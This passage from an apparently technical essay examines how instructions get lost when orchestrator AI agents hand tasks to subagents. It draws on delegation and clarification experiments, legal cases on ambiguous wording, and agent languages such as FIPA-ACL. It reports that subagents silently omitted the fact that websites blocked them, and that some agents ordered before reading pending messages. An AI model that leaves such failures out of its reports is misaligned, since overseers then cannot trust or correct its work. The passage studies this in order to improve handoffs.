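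The maxim would not have helped with the song. "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron exists and fits the whole description, so the subagent had no sign of a mistake. Even if it had suspected one, it would not have had enough information to identify the intended work, because without "song" and "by Lord Huron" the message contains only a title that a song and a novel share.

Judges have disagreed over a similar case. In 1832 James Walker of Washington left his brother Henry "lot numbered six, in square four hundred and three", with the buildings on it. That lot existed, but it was empty and Walker had never owned it. He owned lot three in square 406, which had a house on it and which the will left to nobody. The Supreme Court decided in *Patch v. White* (U.S. Reports, 1886) that Walker had swapped the numbers and that Henry should have the lot with the house. Four justices dissented, arguing that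 the will exactly described a real lot, so there was no ambiguity to resolve and the court was making a new will.

A subagent with only the handoff is in the dissenters' position, because the message fits a real song and the subagent has nothing to compare it with. The majority could find the mistake because the rest of the will showed that Walker meant to give away his own property, and they had evidence of what he owned. The user's full list would have given the subagent similar context. If it had found that the other four titles were new novels, it could reasonably have suspected that the fifth was one too.

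A legal case shows how a recipient's own information can help it notice an error in a one-way message. According to Estates Gazette's *Mannai Investment Co Ltd v Eagle Star Assurance Co Ltd*, a tenant could end two leases on their third anniversary by giving notice. The leases had begun on 13 January, but the tenant's notices gave 12 January as the end date. The House of Lords held in 1997 that the notices were valid. The landlord had the leases and could check the date against them. An orchestrator that attaches the user's request gives its subagent the same chance to notice a wrong detail.

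Unlike a court reading a will, a subagent can also reply to the author of its instructions. It could have reported that it found no film called *The Calamity Club* but that a novel of that name came out in 2026. The orchestrator, which had the original request, could then have seen that the user had never mentioned a film. Silently answering "2026" would have given the user the right year here, but a subagent that silently corrects its instructions will sometimes change instructions that were right.

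### Errors that never reached the orchestrator

The reply to a handoff can also lose information. In one run about economic growth, the orchestrator told a subagent to get the figure from the World Bank's website. This was reasonable, since the correct answers in the experiment came from World Bank data. But the subagent couldn't open a page because the site's rules barred automated visitors, and it didn't mention this in its reply. The orchestrator never learned of the block and sent further requests that ran into it too.

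Failed page visits were common in every set-up. Websites refused 13% of attempts to open a page by single agents, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. On items with such a refusal, single agents answered correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The gap was smaller on items where a page opened but had no readable text. Single agents got 60% of those right, compared with 50% under forced delegation and 45% under optional delegation.

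Some of this gap would exist without any failed pages, because delegation was slightly less accurate overall. Averaged over older and newer facts, single agents were right about 76% of the time and forced delegation about 72%. A refused page therefore seems to have made little difference to single agents but a large one under delegation, although the items with refused pages may also have been harder in other ways. Unreported errors are a plausible explanation, since a single agent knows which site refused it and can try another. Another is that a subagent has only two searches in which to find a different source.

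An orchestrator that receives only a year also has little basis for judging whether it is correct. In one trace, a subagent running on GPT-OSS-120B correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator put the date at 2022 and judged the answer wrong. Orchestrators questioned or rejected only about 3% of all answers and at most 0.3% of correct ones.

Much more often, the orchestrators repeated the same request. They immediately delegated the same task again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of correct answers about newer ones. The rates for all answers, right or wrong, were almost the same, at 6.6% and 8.6%, so recognizing bad answers was evidently not why the orchestrators repeated requests. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks on older growth figures, where it got at least 97% of them right.

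Asking two subagents the same question can be a sensible check when the answer matters, but if the orchestrator repeats its own mistake in the message, both will look for the same nonexistent film.

### The fixes that Stojanovska and colleagues tried

Telling subagents to report the addresses of pages they couldn't open had mixed results. On recent growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44% under forced delegation and from 43% to 51% under optional delegation. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 73% to 64% under forced delegation and from 70% to 62% under optional delegation. Each condition had only 30 requests, so changes of this size may be due to chance. Even if GPT-5's gain was real, it recovered only 9 of the 54 points lost to forced delegation, so unreported pages can't have been the whole problem.

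The other instruction was meant to stop agents from repeating searches. In 9% of 5,577 pairs of consecutive searches for the same item, the second search only reworded the first. For example, GPT-OSS-120B followed "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". For GPT-5, the share was 8% as a single agent and 19% under delegation. When Stojanovska and colleagues told agents not to reword searches this way, the share on the book questions fell slightly for Qwen3-30B, from 19.4% to 17.7%, and rose for GPT-5, from 4.4% to 6.6%.

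The researchers did not test a ban on added details because some of those details help. For example, an orchestrator's note that *Sebring* was by Kristen Ashley helped the subagent find the right work. They also point out that giving the orchestrator every subagent's full trace would restore the lost information but defeat the purpose of using separate contexts.

Requiring sources takes less work and also makes replies easier to check. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, makes subagents attach a web address to every important conclusion, so that the main agent can tell a well-supported finding from an invented one. A link to the publisher's page might have settled whether *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016 or 2022. A link would not have helped with "The Night We Met", because the orchestrator would have expected a page about a Lord Huron song.

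That mistake has to be caught in the handoff, where the orchestrator could include its guess without presenting it as the user's request. It could write: "The user wants the release year of 'The Night We Met' and doesn't say what it is. It may be the Lord Huron song. The full list of titles is below." A good guess would still speed up the search, and a subagent that found a 2026 novel with the same title would know that the user might mean the novel. The experiment didn't test such a message, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

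## Experiments with agents that ask before acting

A subagent that looks for a film called *The Calamity Club* and finds only a novel could ask the orchestrator what the user wanted. Agents often don't ask, and failing to ask for clarification made up about 7% of the failures in the MAST study. Several research groups have tried to change this. It is fairly easy to make an agent ask more questions, but much harder to make it ask only when it needs to.

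### A clarifier between agents

*AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small language model that reads each message passed between agents. This clarifier either lets the message through or holds it back and asks a short question. The rest of the system stays the same.

To decide what the clarifier should look for, annotators went through 824 logs of multi-agent runs and sorted the errors they found into four classes:

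- Data gap (29.1% of errors): the message leaves out something the next agent needs. In one programming task, an agent planned to check the first letter of a string and didn't cover the empty string, which has no first letter.
- Referential drift (27.3%): a name or symbol comes to stand for the wrong thing. In a word problem about an egg hunt, Tank's second total was 20 below Tank's own first total, but an agent wrote it as 20 below Emma's.
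- Signal corruption (36.8%): the message contains a wrong fact, unit or result. A student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent took a quarter of the whole book and passed on that 50 pages were left, when the answer is 60.
- Capability gap (6.8%): the work reaches an agent with the wrong skills. An "Economist" agent, asked how much a tree had grown, answered "2 years".

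Data gaps and referential drift, the classes closest to gaps and referential ambiguity, make up 56% of these errors. That is more than the 8% to 43% that unclear communication could explain in the MAST study, but the two lists cover different problems. For example, MAST includes repeating a step and stopping too early, which fit none of these four classes.

For each message, the clarifier sees the user's request, the sender, the receiver, the message and their recent exchange. If it decides to ask, it chooses an agent, usually the sender or the receiver, and writes one question. In the book example, it asked whether "one quarter" meant a quarter of the remainder. In the tree example, it sent the job to an agent that could do the calculation. Lin and colleagues define the aim as

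$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[U(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le B,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the clarifier's parameters, $\tau$ for a run, $U$ for success at the task, $C$ for the time and tokens spent on questions, and $B$ for the budget.

Lin and colleagues trained the clarifier in two stages. First, a larger model labelled each message from failed runs with an error class (or none), an agent to ask and a question, and the clarifier learned to imitate these labels. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A question that resolved the problem earned 1 point, a question that made another necessary lost 1 point, and not asking scored 0. They also penalised frequent questions, gave a bonus for correct formatting, and rewarded a correct final answer, with a weight that grew during training.

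Under this scheme, a clarifier isn't penalized on a message where it should have asked a question but didn't, so it can learn about missed questions only from the final answer. Training on the final answer alone helped very little. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, one multi-agent system solved 79.0% of tasks without a clarifier, 79.7% with a clarifier trained only on final answers, and 83.6% with the fully trained one.

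The tests covered four existing multi-agent systems, using GPT-4o-mini for the tasks and a clarifier with only 4 billion parameters. The gains below are ranges across all four systems, and the costs across three.

| Benchmark | Gain in percentage points | Added time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.6 to 2.4 | 8% to 16% | 5% to 10% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 3.6 to 4.5 | 6% to 12% | 6% to 9% |
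| HumanEval (programming) | 2.3 to 2.4 | 3% to 6% | 3% to 5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3.9 to 4.2 | 11% to 19% | 6% to 9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 4.1 to 4.5 | 3% to 7% | 5% to 8% |

The average gain was 3.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the system. The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 4.69 points, but that figure comes from runs that used the much larger GPT-5 as the clarifier, which increased the running time by 21% to 40%. The abstract also gives the added time as less than 10%, but the small clarifier exceeded that on three of the five benchmarks. In a repeat with different settings, one system did slightly worse on GSM8K with the clarifier than without it.

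One question was enough to resolve 82.5% of the data gaps the clarifier asked about, but only 58.3% of the cases of referential drift. One fact can often fill a data gap, whereas a mixed-up symbol may already have spread through several lines of working.

The benchmark questions are complete, so an agent could have avoided most of these errors by rereading the question. The clarifier's questions often contain the correction, as in the book example. The experiment is therefore good evidence for checking each message against the user's request, but weaker evidence that an agent can learn a fact that only another agent has.

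### Software tasks with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether agents could recover facts they lacked. It used 500 bug reports from Python projects, and human reviewers had judged every report clear enough to work from. GPT-4o shortened each report, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages.

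Coding agents then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full report and the locations of the files to change. If asked about anything else, it replied that it didn't have that information.

Every model fixed significantly more faults when it could ask questions, though none did as well as with the full report. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These figures can make the recovery look larger than it was. If a model fixed 50% of faults with full reports, 30% with short ones and 40% with questions, it would reach 80% of its success rate on full reports but recover only half of the 20 percentage points it lost with short ones.

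Agents that asked good questions didn't always fix the fault. By one measure, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the faults and Haiku 26.8%. The Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions whose answers weren't in it. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, many of them before looking at the code. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them anyway. Like the Sonnet models, a subagent with an unclear handoff about Northgate should search the company's files before it asks which Northgate is meant.

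In this test the instructions required the models to ask questions, because they almost never asked otherwise. A separate experiment made questions optional and gave each agent either a full or a short report. The next table shows how often models failed to ask about a short report and how often they asked needlessly about a full one. The neutral prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt said asking was critical to success.

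| Model | Failed to ask, neutral | Asked needlessly, neutral | Failed to ask, strong | Asked needlessly, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with the stronger prompt. Llama began to ask about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. The short reports were also easy cases, because real users who write vague reports tend to include more concrete detail, which makes the missing parts harder to notice.

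### Agents in 2026

Newer models still ask too little, and many of the questions they do ask are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information-finding tasks, where users most often left out requirements, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions in total. Of these, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were about something the task didn't require.

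On tasks that required action, how often agents asked depended heavily on what the user had said. When the user wanted to review the work first, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

Agents seem to have less trouble wording questions than recognising when to ask them. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the questions were nearly always specific and easy to answer, but the agents often failed to recognise that they needed to ask.

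*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, hides the missing or contradictory information so that an agent discovers it only after it has started work. Its score combines precision $P$, the share of questions that address a real obstacle, with recall $R$, the share of obstacles that the agent asks about:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose a task has five obstacles and an agent asks ten questions, four of which each uncover a different obstacle. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its score is 0.53. If it asked a hundred questions to find the fifth obstacle, recall would rise to 1, but precision would fall to 0.05 and the score to about 0.1. Frontier coding agents did badly on this benchmark. Some were confident in a wrong belief and never detected a gap, while others detected their uncertainty but still made the error, or asked questions too broad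 to help.

Training can improve this judgment. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on a version of the HiL-Bench score asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in fields it hadn't trained on. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, vague and clear. Agents using other methods in the comparison asked about as often but judged less well, so the number of questions is a poor measure of success.

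### People in a building game

People also let many ambiguities pass without asking about them. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a task in the video game Minecraft, in which an "architect" who can see the target structure tells a "builder" where to put coloured blocks. They then gave language models the same conversations up to a given point and compared the models' replies with what the people had done.

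The human builders almost never asked about an ambiguous reference. In one conversation, the architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed, and the architect replied that it was "not the one you just placed". The builder then moved the blocks and asked, "like that?" A language model given the same instruction asked which of two places the architect meant. Across 16 ambiguous references to objects, people asked about none when they came up, while Llama 3.3 70B asked about five.

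People asked mainly about missing details, such as the colour of the blocks or the direction of a row. They also asked for approval after building something, which the models didn't do. The comparison is weak evidence of how readily models ask on their own, because their prompt required them to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear.

Guessing was probably sensible for the builders, because a misplaced block is easy to remove and the architect was watching. A subagent usually works unobserved until it returns its report, so a wrong guess can go uncorrected for the whole task.

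### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has noticed an uncertainty and has a best reading of what to do. Let $q$ be the chance that this reading is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is, and $c$ the cost of asking, including the delay. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

$$q \times L > c.$$

This resembles the earlier rule for deciding whether an orchestrator should write a term into a handoff, except that it leaves out the chance that the question will arise, because the question has already arisen.

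Suppose a handoff tells a subagent to send Northgate a notice of breach. The subagent has found two companies the name could refer to and thinks Northgate Packaging is the right one, with a 20% chance of being wrong. A notice to the wrong company would do $2,000 of damage, which makes the expected loss from guessing $400. A question to the orchestrator costs 50 cents, so the subagent should ask.

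Suppose the handoff asks for a list of late deliveries without saying how to sort it. The subagent has a 40% chance of choosing a sort order the manager dislikes, but the manager can re-sort the list with 25 cents' worth of effort. The expected loss is 10 cents, so the subagent should choose a sort order without asking.

The rule works only if the agent has a reasonable estimate of $q$. At these prices, it should ask about the notice whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 4,000. A subagent that opened one folder and never saw the other company might put the chance at 1 in 10,000, which is far too low. It would then calculate an expected loss of 20 cents and send the notice without asking. Overestimating $q$ produces needless questions, like those Llama asked about 93% of the full reports.

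A developer can often estimate $L$ more reliably than an agent can estimate $q$. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, and used the results to train a model to ask about the ones that matter. For actions that are hard to undo, a developer can require the agent to ask every time. For example, a rule that the subagent must confirm the recipient before sending any legal notice would work even if the subagent was certain of the recipient.

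The rule also assumes that the answer is right. In a typical failure from *PersonaCUABench*, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so the task failed, although the agent had succeeded with the original request and no question. If an answer corrects a wrong reading with probability $a$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$, asking reduces the chance of error by

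$$qa - (1 - q)b.$$

With a 5% chance of error, an 80% chance that the answer helps when there is an error, and a 9% chance that it spoils a correct reading, asking would help in 4% of cases and do harm in 8.55%. It would therefore make results worse overall, even if it added no overhead. An orchestrator that still has the user's request in its context should give better answers than these simulated users did, at least about anything the request covers.

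### The duty to inquire

American courts ordinarily interpret an ambiguous term in a government contract against the government if the government drafted it. In *Beacon Construction Co. v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims limited this protection by requiring bidders to ask about obvious omissions or conflicts in the documents before bidding. A bidder that stays silent can't later insist on the reading that suits it, and it bears the loss.

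Suppose the drawings for a barracks show shutters on 40 windows and the written specification requires them on 60. A builder notices, says nothing and bases its price on 40. If the government then demands 60, the builder must supply the other 20 at its own expense. Otherwise builders could win contracts by bidding on the cheaper reading, then claim more money afterwards. Asking before bidding closes also lets the government correct the documents for every bidder. Like a penalty default, the duty to ask places the expense on the party that could have spoken up but didn't.

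The duty to ask covers only patent ambiguities, which a reasonable bidder would notice. If the ambiguity is hidden and the bidder's reading is reasonable, the usual rule of reading ambiguities against the drafter still protects the bidder. Extending the duty to hidden ambiguities would punish bidders without producing any questions, because nobody could be expected to notice such ambiguities.

A developer could give subagents a similar duty by adding a line to their standing instructions: "If a name matches more than one company, ask before contacting either." This would help once a search had turned up both Northgates, but it would not have helped with the handoff about the song "The Night We Met" or the specification for the water tank, because the readers saw nothing to ask about. The orchestrator, or a clarifier that can see the original request, has to catch such mistakes.

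An agent that must ask before acting also needs someone to answer, so some agent protocols include a status for tasks that are waiting for input. In EntCollabBench, a subagent asked for a missing article and never got a reply.

### Messages that arrive unread

Sometimes an agent doesn't need to ask, because another agent has already sent the answer. In *Worse Together*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave 4 to 16 simulated users an agent each and had the agents arrange a shared meal or booking. One user in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

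The request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed orders, depending on the model. But it was in that agent's context when the order was placed in only 47% to 67%, because agents often ordered before receiving their latest messages. House rules against ordering too early helped, but the groups still did worse than a single agent serving everyone.

The researchers then reran failed orders with a check in the ordering software that refused to place an order while the agent had unread messages. Rerunning with the check fixed 73.1% of the failed orders with Claude Opus 5 and 62.3% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% without it. The software only has to count unread messages, so the check works even when the agent doesn't detect that it is missing something. But the check can't make the agent act on what it reads. In the original runs, the final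 order met the request only 56% to 68% of the time even when the request was in the ordering agent's context.

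## FIPA-ACL: an agent language with defined meanings

Clarifying questions and checks for unread messages deal with misunderstandings one message at a time. In the 1990s, researchers tried to prevent misunderstandings by giving agents a formal language in which every message had a defined meaning. The main standard, FIPA-ACL, uses logical rules to define acts such as informing and requesting. But it leaves the words inside a message for others to define, so using FIPA-ACL alone would not have made clear to a subagent which Northgate to investigate.

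### Bidding for work

An older system, the Contract Net, had message forms for assigning tasks. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how networked computers can use it to share work by bidding. A machine with a task to assign becomes the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement. Idle machines bid, and the manager awards the contract to the most suitable bidder.

Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Machine 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it looks for machines that do. Its announcement has four main slots:

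- a short description of the task, with the manager's position
- eligibility: bidders must have a sensor and be in area A
- the form of a bid: the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor
- a deadline for bids, 17:30 on 28 February 1979.

Machine 42 offers three sensors, and machine 25 awards it a contract to use two of them.

A bidder can also list what it lacks. For example, if it doesn't have a necessary procedure, its bid can require the manager to send the procedure with the award. A manager can also skip the bidding and award the contract directly to a machine it has already chosen. That machine then accepts or refuses, with a reason. An orchestrator's handoff resembles a direct award, except that the subagent usually starts work without first accepting the task or listing what is missing.

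Smith acknowledged that deciding what to write in each slot was still difficult and was left to the user. The system came with a few general terms, such as "task" and "type", and the user had to add others, such as "sensor". Anthropic's four-part brief has the same limitation.

### Performatives

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US military research programme around 1990. It separated a message's content from its performative, the kind of act the message performs. The idea comes from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a form of action. In an example from teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), the same content, that the door is closed, can appear in a statement, a request or a question, depending on the performative.

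KQML's developers at first defined its performatives only informally, and different projects ended up with incompatible dialects. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body in Geneva, wanted a language with stricter definitions. It based its agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, on Arcol, which *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) describes as part of a system for communication between people and computers. The final standard library of acts (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 performatives.

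Part of the Northgate task might look like this in FIPA-ACL, with invented names and numbers:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name orchestrator)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name records-agent))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name records-agent)
       (list-late-deliveries
         :supplier S-104
         :agreement A-2025-17)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology purchasing
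  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id orchestrator-0017)
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Performative (here "request") | Gives the kind of act |
| Sender and receiver | Identify the two agents |
| Content | Describes the action that the sender wants |
| Language | Names the formal language of the content |
| Ontology | Names the vocabulary that defines terms such as "list-late-deliveries" |
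| Protocol | Names the expected sequence of messages, in which the receiver agrees or refuses and later reports the result |
| Conversation identifier | Links the replies to this request |

FIPA's companion standard on message structure (2002) lists thirteen fields. Only the performative is required in every message, but a message that names a protocol must also have a conversation identifier.

Several other performatives would suit handoffs that went wrong in the experiments. An agent uses "request-when" to ask another agent to act as soon as some condition becomes true. In EntCollabBench, an agent could have used it to ask the testing agent to change a file once the new branch existed. An agent uses "failure" to report that an action it attempted failed, and why. The search subagents didn't report this when a website refused them, and the performative would have helped only if they had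 sent it.

None of the 22 performatives is for forbidding an action. To pass on the manager's ban, the orchestrator would have to inform the subagent of its own intention that Northgate not be contacted, or include the ban in the content of the request.

### What "inform" means

FIPA defines each act by its feasibility preconditions (FP), which must hold before an agent may perform it, and its rational effect (RE), which is what the agent hopes to achieve. If agent $i$ informs agent $j$ of a proposition $\varphi$, the conditions are

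$$\text{FP: } B_i\varphi \land \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \lor \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi)$$

$$\text{RE: } B_j\varphi.$$

$B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ either believes $\varphi$ or believes that $\varphi$ is false. $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ is unsure whether $\varphi$ is true but thinks one answer is more likely.

Suppose a subagent informs the orchestrator that delivery 14 was late. The subagent must believe this itself, and it must not believe that the orchestrator already has an opinion on the matter. The message is meant to make the orchestrator believe it too, but FIPA doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on whether the orchestrator trusts the subagent.

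The subagent doesn't have to find out what the orchestrator knows. But if it thinks the orchestrator is unsure about the delivery and considers "late" more likely, it should use "confirm". To correct a false belief, it should use "disconfirm". If it thinks the orchestrator already knows, it has no reason to send anything. A subagent that repeats its main finding at the end of a report is therefore, strictly speaking, misusing "inform".

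Even this standard defines "request" inconsistently. Its main entry bars a sender from requesting an action that it believes the receiver already intends to do. The formal annex requires the sender to believe that the receiver does not already have the action as a goal. A sender that knows nothing about the receiver's plans may therefore make the request under the main entry but not under the annex.

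### The "not-understood" reply

An agent that can't understand a message replies with "not-understood". In the reply, it identifies the message, gives a reason and tells the sender that the message has had no effect. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent sends this reply to a question because it doesn't recognise the ontology the question names. "Not-understood" is the only performative that every compliant agent has to support.

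The reply is useful when the receiver knows that it hasn't understood. The subagent that looked up a song instead of a novel had clear instructions, so it would have had no reason to send that reply. FIPA has a separate act, "query-ref", for asking what a description refers to. A subagent that found two Northgates could use it to ask which company the orchestrator meant. But an agent may send a query-ref only if it doesn't already have an answer in mind, and a subagent that opened the first folder and looked no further already has an answer.

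### Beliefs that nobody can check

FIPA's definitions depend on what agents believe and intend. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how anyone could test whether a program follows these definitions. To test "inform", a tester must establish whether the program believes what it sends. A program might store "delivery 14: late" in a table, but FIPA's logic doesn't settle whether that entry counts as a belief. Wooldridge concluded that nobody yet knew how to attribute such mental states to programs. FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing compliance.

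Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that a tester can derive from the program. In this sense, a program knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the system that the program can't distinguish from the current one. For example, suppose a warehouse program sets a flag only when a delivery arrives. Whenever the flag is set, the delivery must have arrived, so the program knows about the arrival. A tester can prove this from the code without deciding whether the program has a mind.

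This definition would be hard to use with language models. A subagent's context can contain "Delivery 14 was late" even if it is false, since somebody may have typed the wrong date. So in Wooldridge's sense, the subagent knows very little about the world from reading files.

### Meaning as a public commitment

Singh also had a philosophical objection to relying on private beliefs. Communication is public, and its effects often don't depend on what anyone privately meant. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid even if the person didn't mean to bid, and clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge. Similarly, under contract law, a careless party can be held to the meaning that the other side reasonably attached to the words.

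Singh therefore defined messages by the commitments they create. The notation $C(x, y, G, p)$ means that agent $x$ is committed to agent $y$, within a group $G$, to the truth of $p$. When $x$ informs $y$ that $p$, $x$ makes this commitment. The sender of any message also claims to be sincere and to have the standing to send it. The table paraphrases four of Singh's definitions.

| Act | Main claim | Sincerity | Standing |
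|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | $p$ is true | The sender believes $p$ | The sender has reason to know $p$ |
| Promise | The sender will bring about $p$ | The sender intends to do so | The sender is able to do so |
| Request | The receiver should bring about $p$ | The receiver should intend to do so | The receiver is bound to accept the sender's requests |
| Forbid | The receiver should not bring about $p$ | The receiver should not intend to do so | The sender can bind the receiver |

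A request commits the receiver only if the receiver accepts it or the group already has a rule that the receiver must accept it. For instance, a company could have a rule that subagents carry out the orchestrator's requests.

Suppose a subagent reports that Northgate Packaging made eleven late deliveries. To check this against FIPA's definition, an observer would have to know what the subagent believed. Under Singh's definition, the subagent has committed itself to the number, which anyone with the delivery records can check. Claims of sincerity are still about mental states, and Singh accepted that they were unusable in systems whose agents come from different developers.

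Commitments could also help with a problem in the MAST study, where the labels often didn't show whether an agent had disobeyed an instruction or never received it. If the orchestrator had forbidden contact with Northgate, the log would contain a "forbid" message, and a subagent that emailed the supplier would break the resulting commitment. If the orchestrator had left out the ban, the log would have no such message, and the subagent's email wouldn't break any commitment.

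Agents can still disagree about which commitments exist. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013), by Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, describes a purchase in which messages cross in transit. The customer infers from the messages it has seen that the merchant must deliver the goods, but the merchant has seen different messages and infers that it has no such obligation. Two of the contributors, Jones and Artikis, also doubted that commitments alone could define what messages mean.

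### The words inside the envelope

Agents that share a set of performatives can still understand the content differently. FIPA leaves the content for the receiver to interpret, and warns that an expression referring to something may mean different things to the sender and the receiver. Agents can also understand the content of a commitment differently. If a subagent commits to the claim that Northgate's cartons were late, the truth of the claim still depends on whether the agents count from the promised date or the contract date.

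FIPA's answer was the ontology field. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines a subject's concepts and how they relate. A purchasing ontology could define a late delivery as one that arrives after the date the contract requires, and give each supplier its own number. In the example message, "S-104" can then refer only to Northgate Packaging.

Someone has to write the ontology, and every agent has to use the same version. The standard lets an agent omit the ontology field where the agents already share a vocabulary, which is safe only if they really do. The ontology's writer also has to notice that "late" can be measured from two starting points. The engineers in the water-tank example would probably have written their assumption into an ontology without noticing it, but other engineers could at least have looked up the definition and objected.

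According to Chopra and Singh's slides *Agent Communication* (2012), the meanings of standard performatives are also too broad for most applications, so developers add further meanings without documenting them. Two systems may then both use "request" correctly by the standard but use it with different meanings. Chopra and Singh recommend instead defining acts for each application and expressing their meanings in terms of commitments.

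### The case for FIPA's approach

Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, defended FIPA's work as a set of separate layers for the act, the content, the vocabulary and the sequence of messages, so developers can change one layer without replacing the others. The logic of beliefs can also express distinctions that a simpler language could not. For example, an agent may believe that a goal is achievable without knowing how to achieve it, and another agent would need to treat that agent differently from one that has a plan.

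The layers also made it harder to check a whole message. Poslad conceded that no common model linked them, so it wasn't easy to verify that a request contained an action for the receiver to perform. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes an extension to JADE, a Java platform for building agents, that adds one such check. It stops an agent from sending an "inform" message whose content is an action instead of a proposition. This check needs no access to beliefs, because the mistake is visible in the message.

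FIPA also partly answered the complaint that its standard required agents to have minds. The logic described how an agent should behave, and a simple program's goals could be implicit in how the programmer wrote it. This makes the standard easier to adopt but doesn't help testers, who then have to find a belief that may not be stored anywhere.

FIPA recommended relying on fixed sequences of messages and warned that letting agents choose and interpret messages directly from the logical definitions would be "an extremely ambitious undertaking". A program that follows a fixed sequence only has to recognise that "agree" or "refuse" may come after "request", which it can do without reasoning about beliefs.

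### What developers kept

Developers adopted FIPA-ACL's message format more readily than its logic. Before the extension, JADE made no explicit use of the language's definitions of meaning. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) designed a library of acts with FIPA-compatible syntax but defined them by their effects on commitments. FIPA made the Contract Net one of its standard message sequences.

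In 2013, Chopra and eight colleagues described the broader research field's impact as "somewhat muted" and said its community had failed to grow much. All nine agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems, in which agents come from different developers. Several of them had long advocated commitments as an alternative, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a more neutral group's would be.

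The reasons for FIPA-ACL's limited use are less certain. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that arguments about meaning had crowded out practical problems that developers needed to solve. Poslad's account suggests another reason. Most multi-agent systems came from a single developer, and a team that writes all the agents can agree among themselves on what "late" means, so they have little need for an international standard.

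Language models can read ordinary prose, which removes one reason for a formal language. They can usually tell a request from a statement without a label, and they know many of the words that an ontology would have to define. But a label can still matter when a sentence is meant to be binding. In the handoffs that Sun and colleagues repaired, the label made clear what the sentence was supposed to do, as a performative does.

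An orchestrator could label each part of a handoff as background, a request or a prohibition without using formal logic. Labels can't restore a prohibition that the orchestrator leaves out, but a required field for prohibitions might prevent the omission. To leave out the manager's ban, the orchestrator would have to write "none" in that field while the words "Do not contact them" were still in its context. A developer could add the field to one company's prompts or to messages sent through a current protocol such as A2A.

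## A2A and proposals for explicit delegation terms

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for handing tasks between agents, even when they come from different developers. It standardises how agents describe themselves, report progress and ask for missing information. It doesn't standardise the terms of the task, so a valid A2A message can be as unclear as the original Northgate handoff. Developers can add required fields that catch some omissions, but the experimental evidence that a fixed format works better than clear prose is limited.

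### Cards, messages, tasks and artifacts

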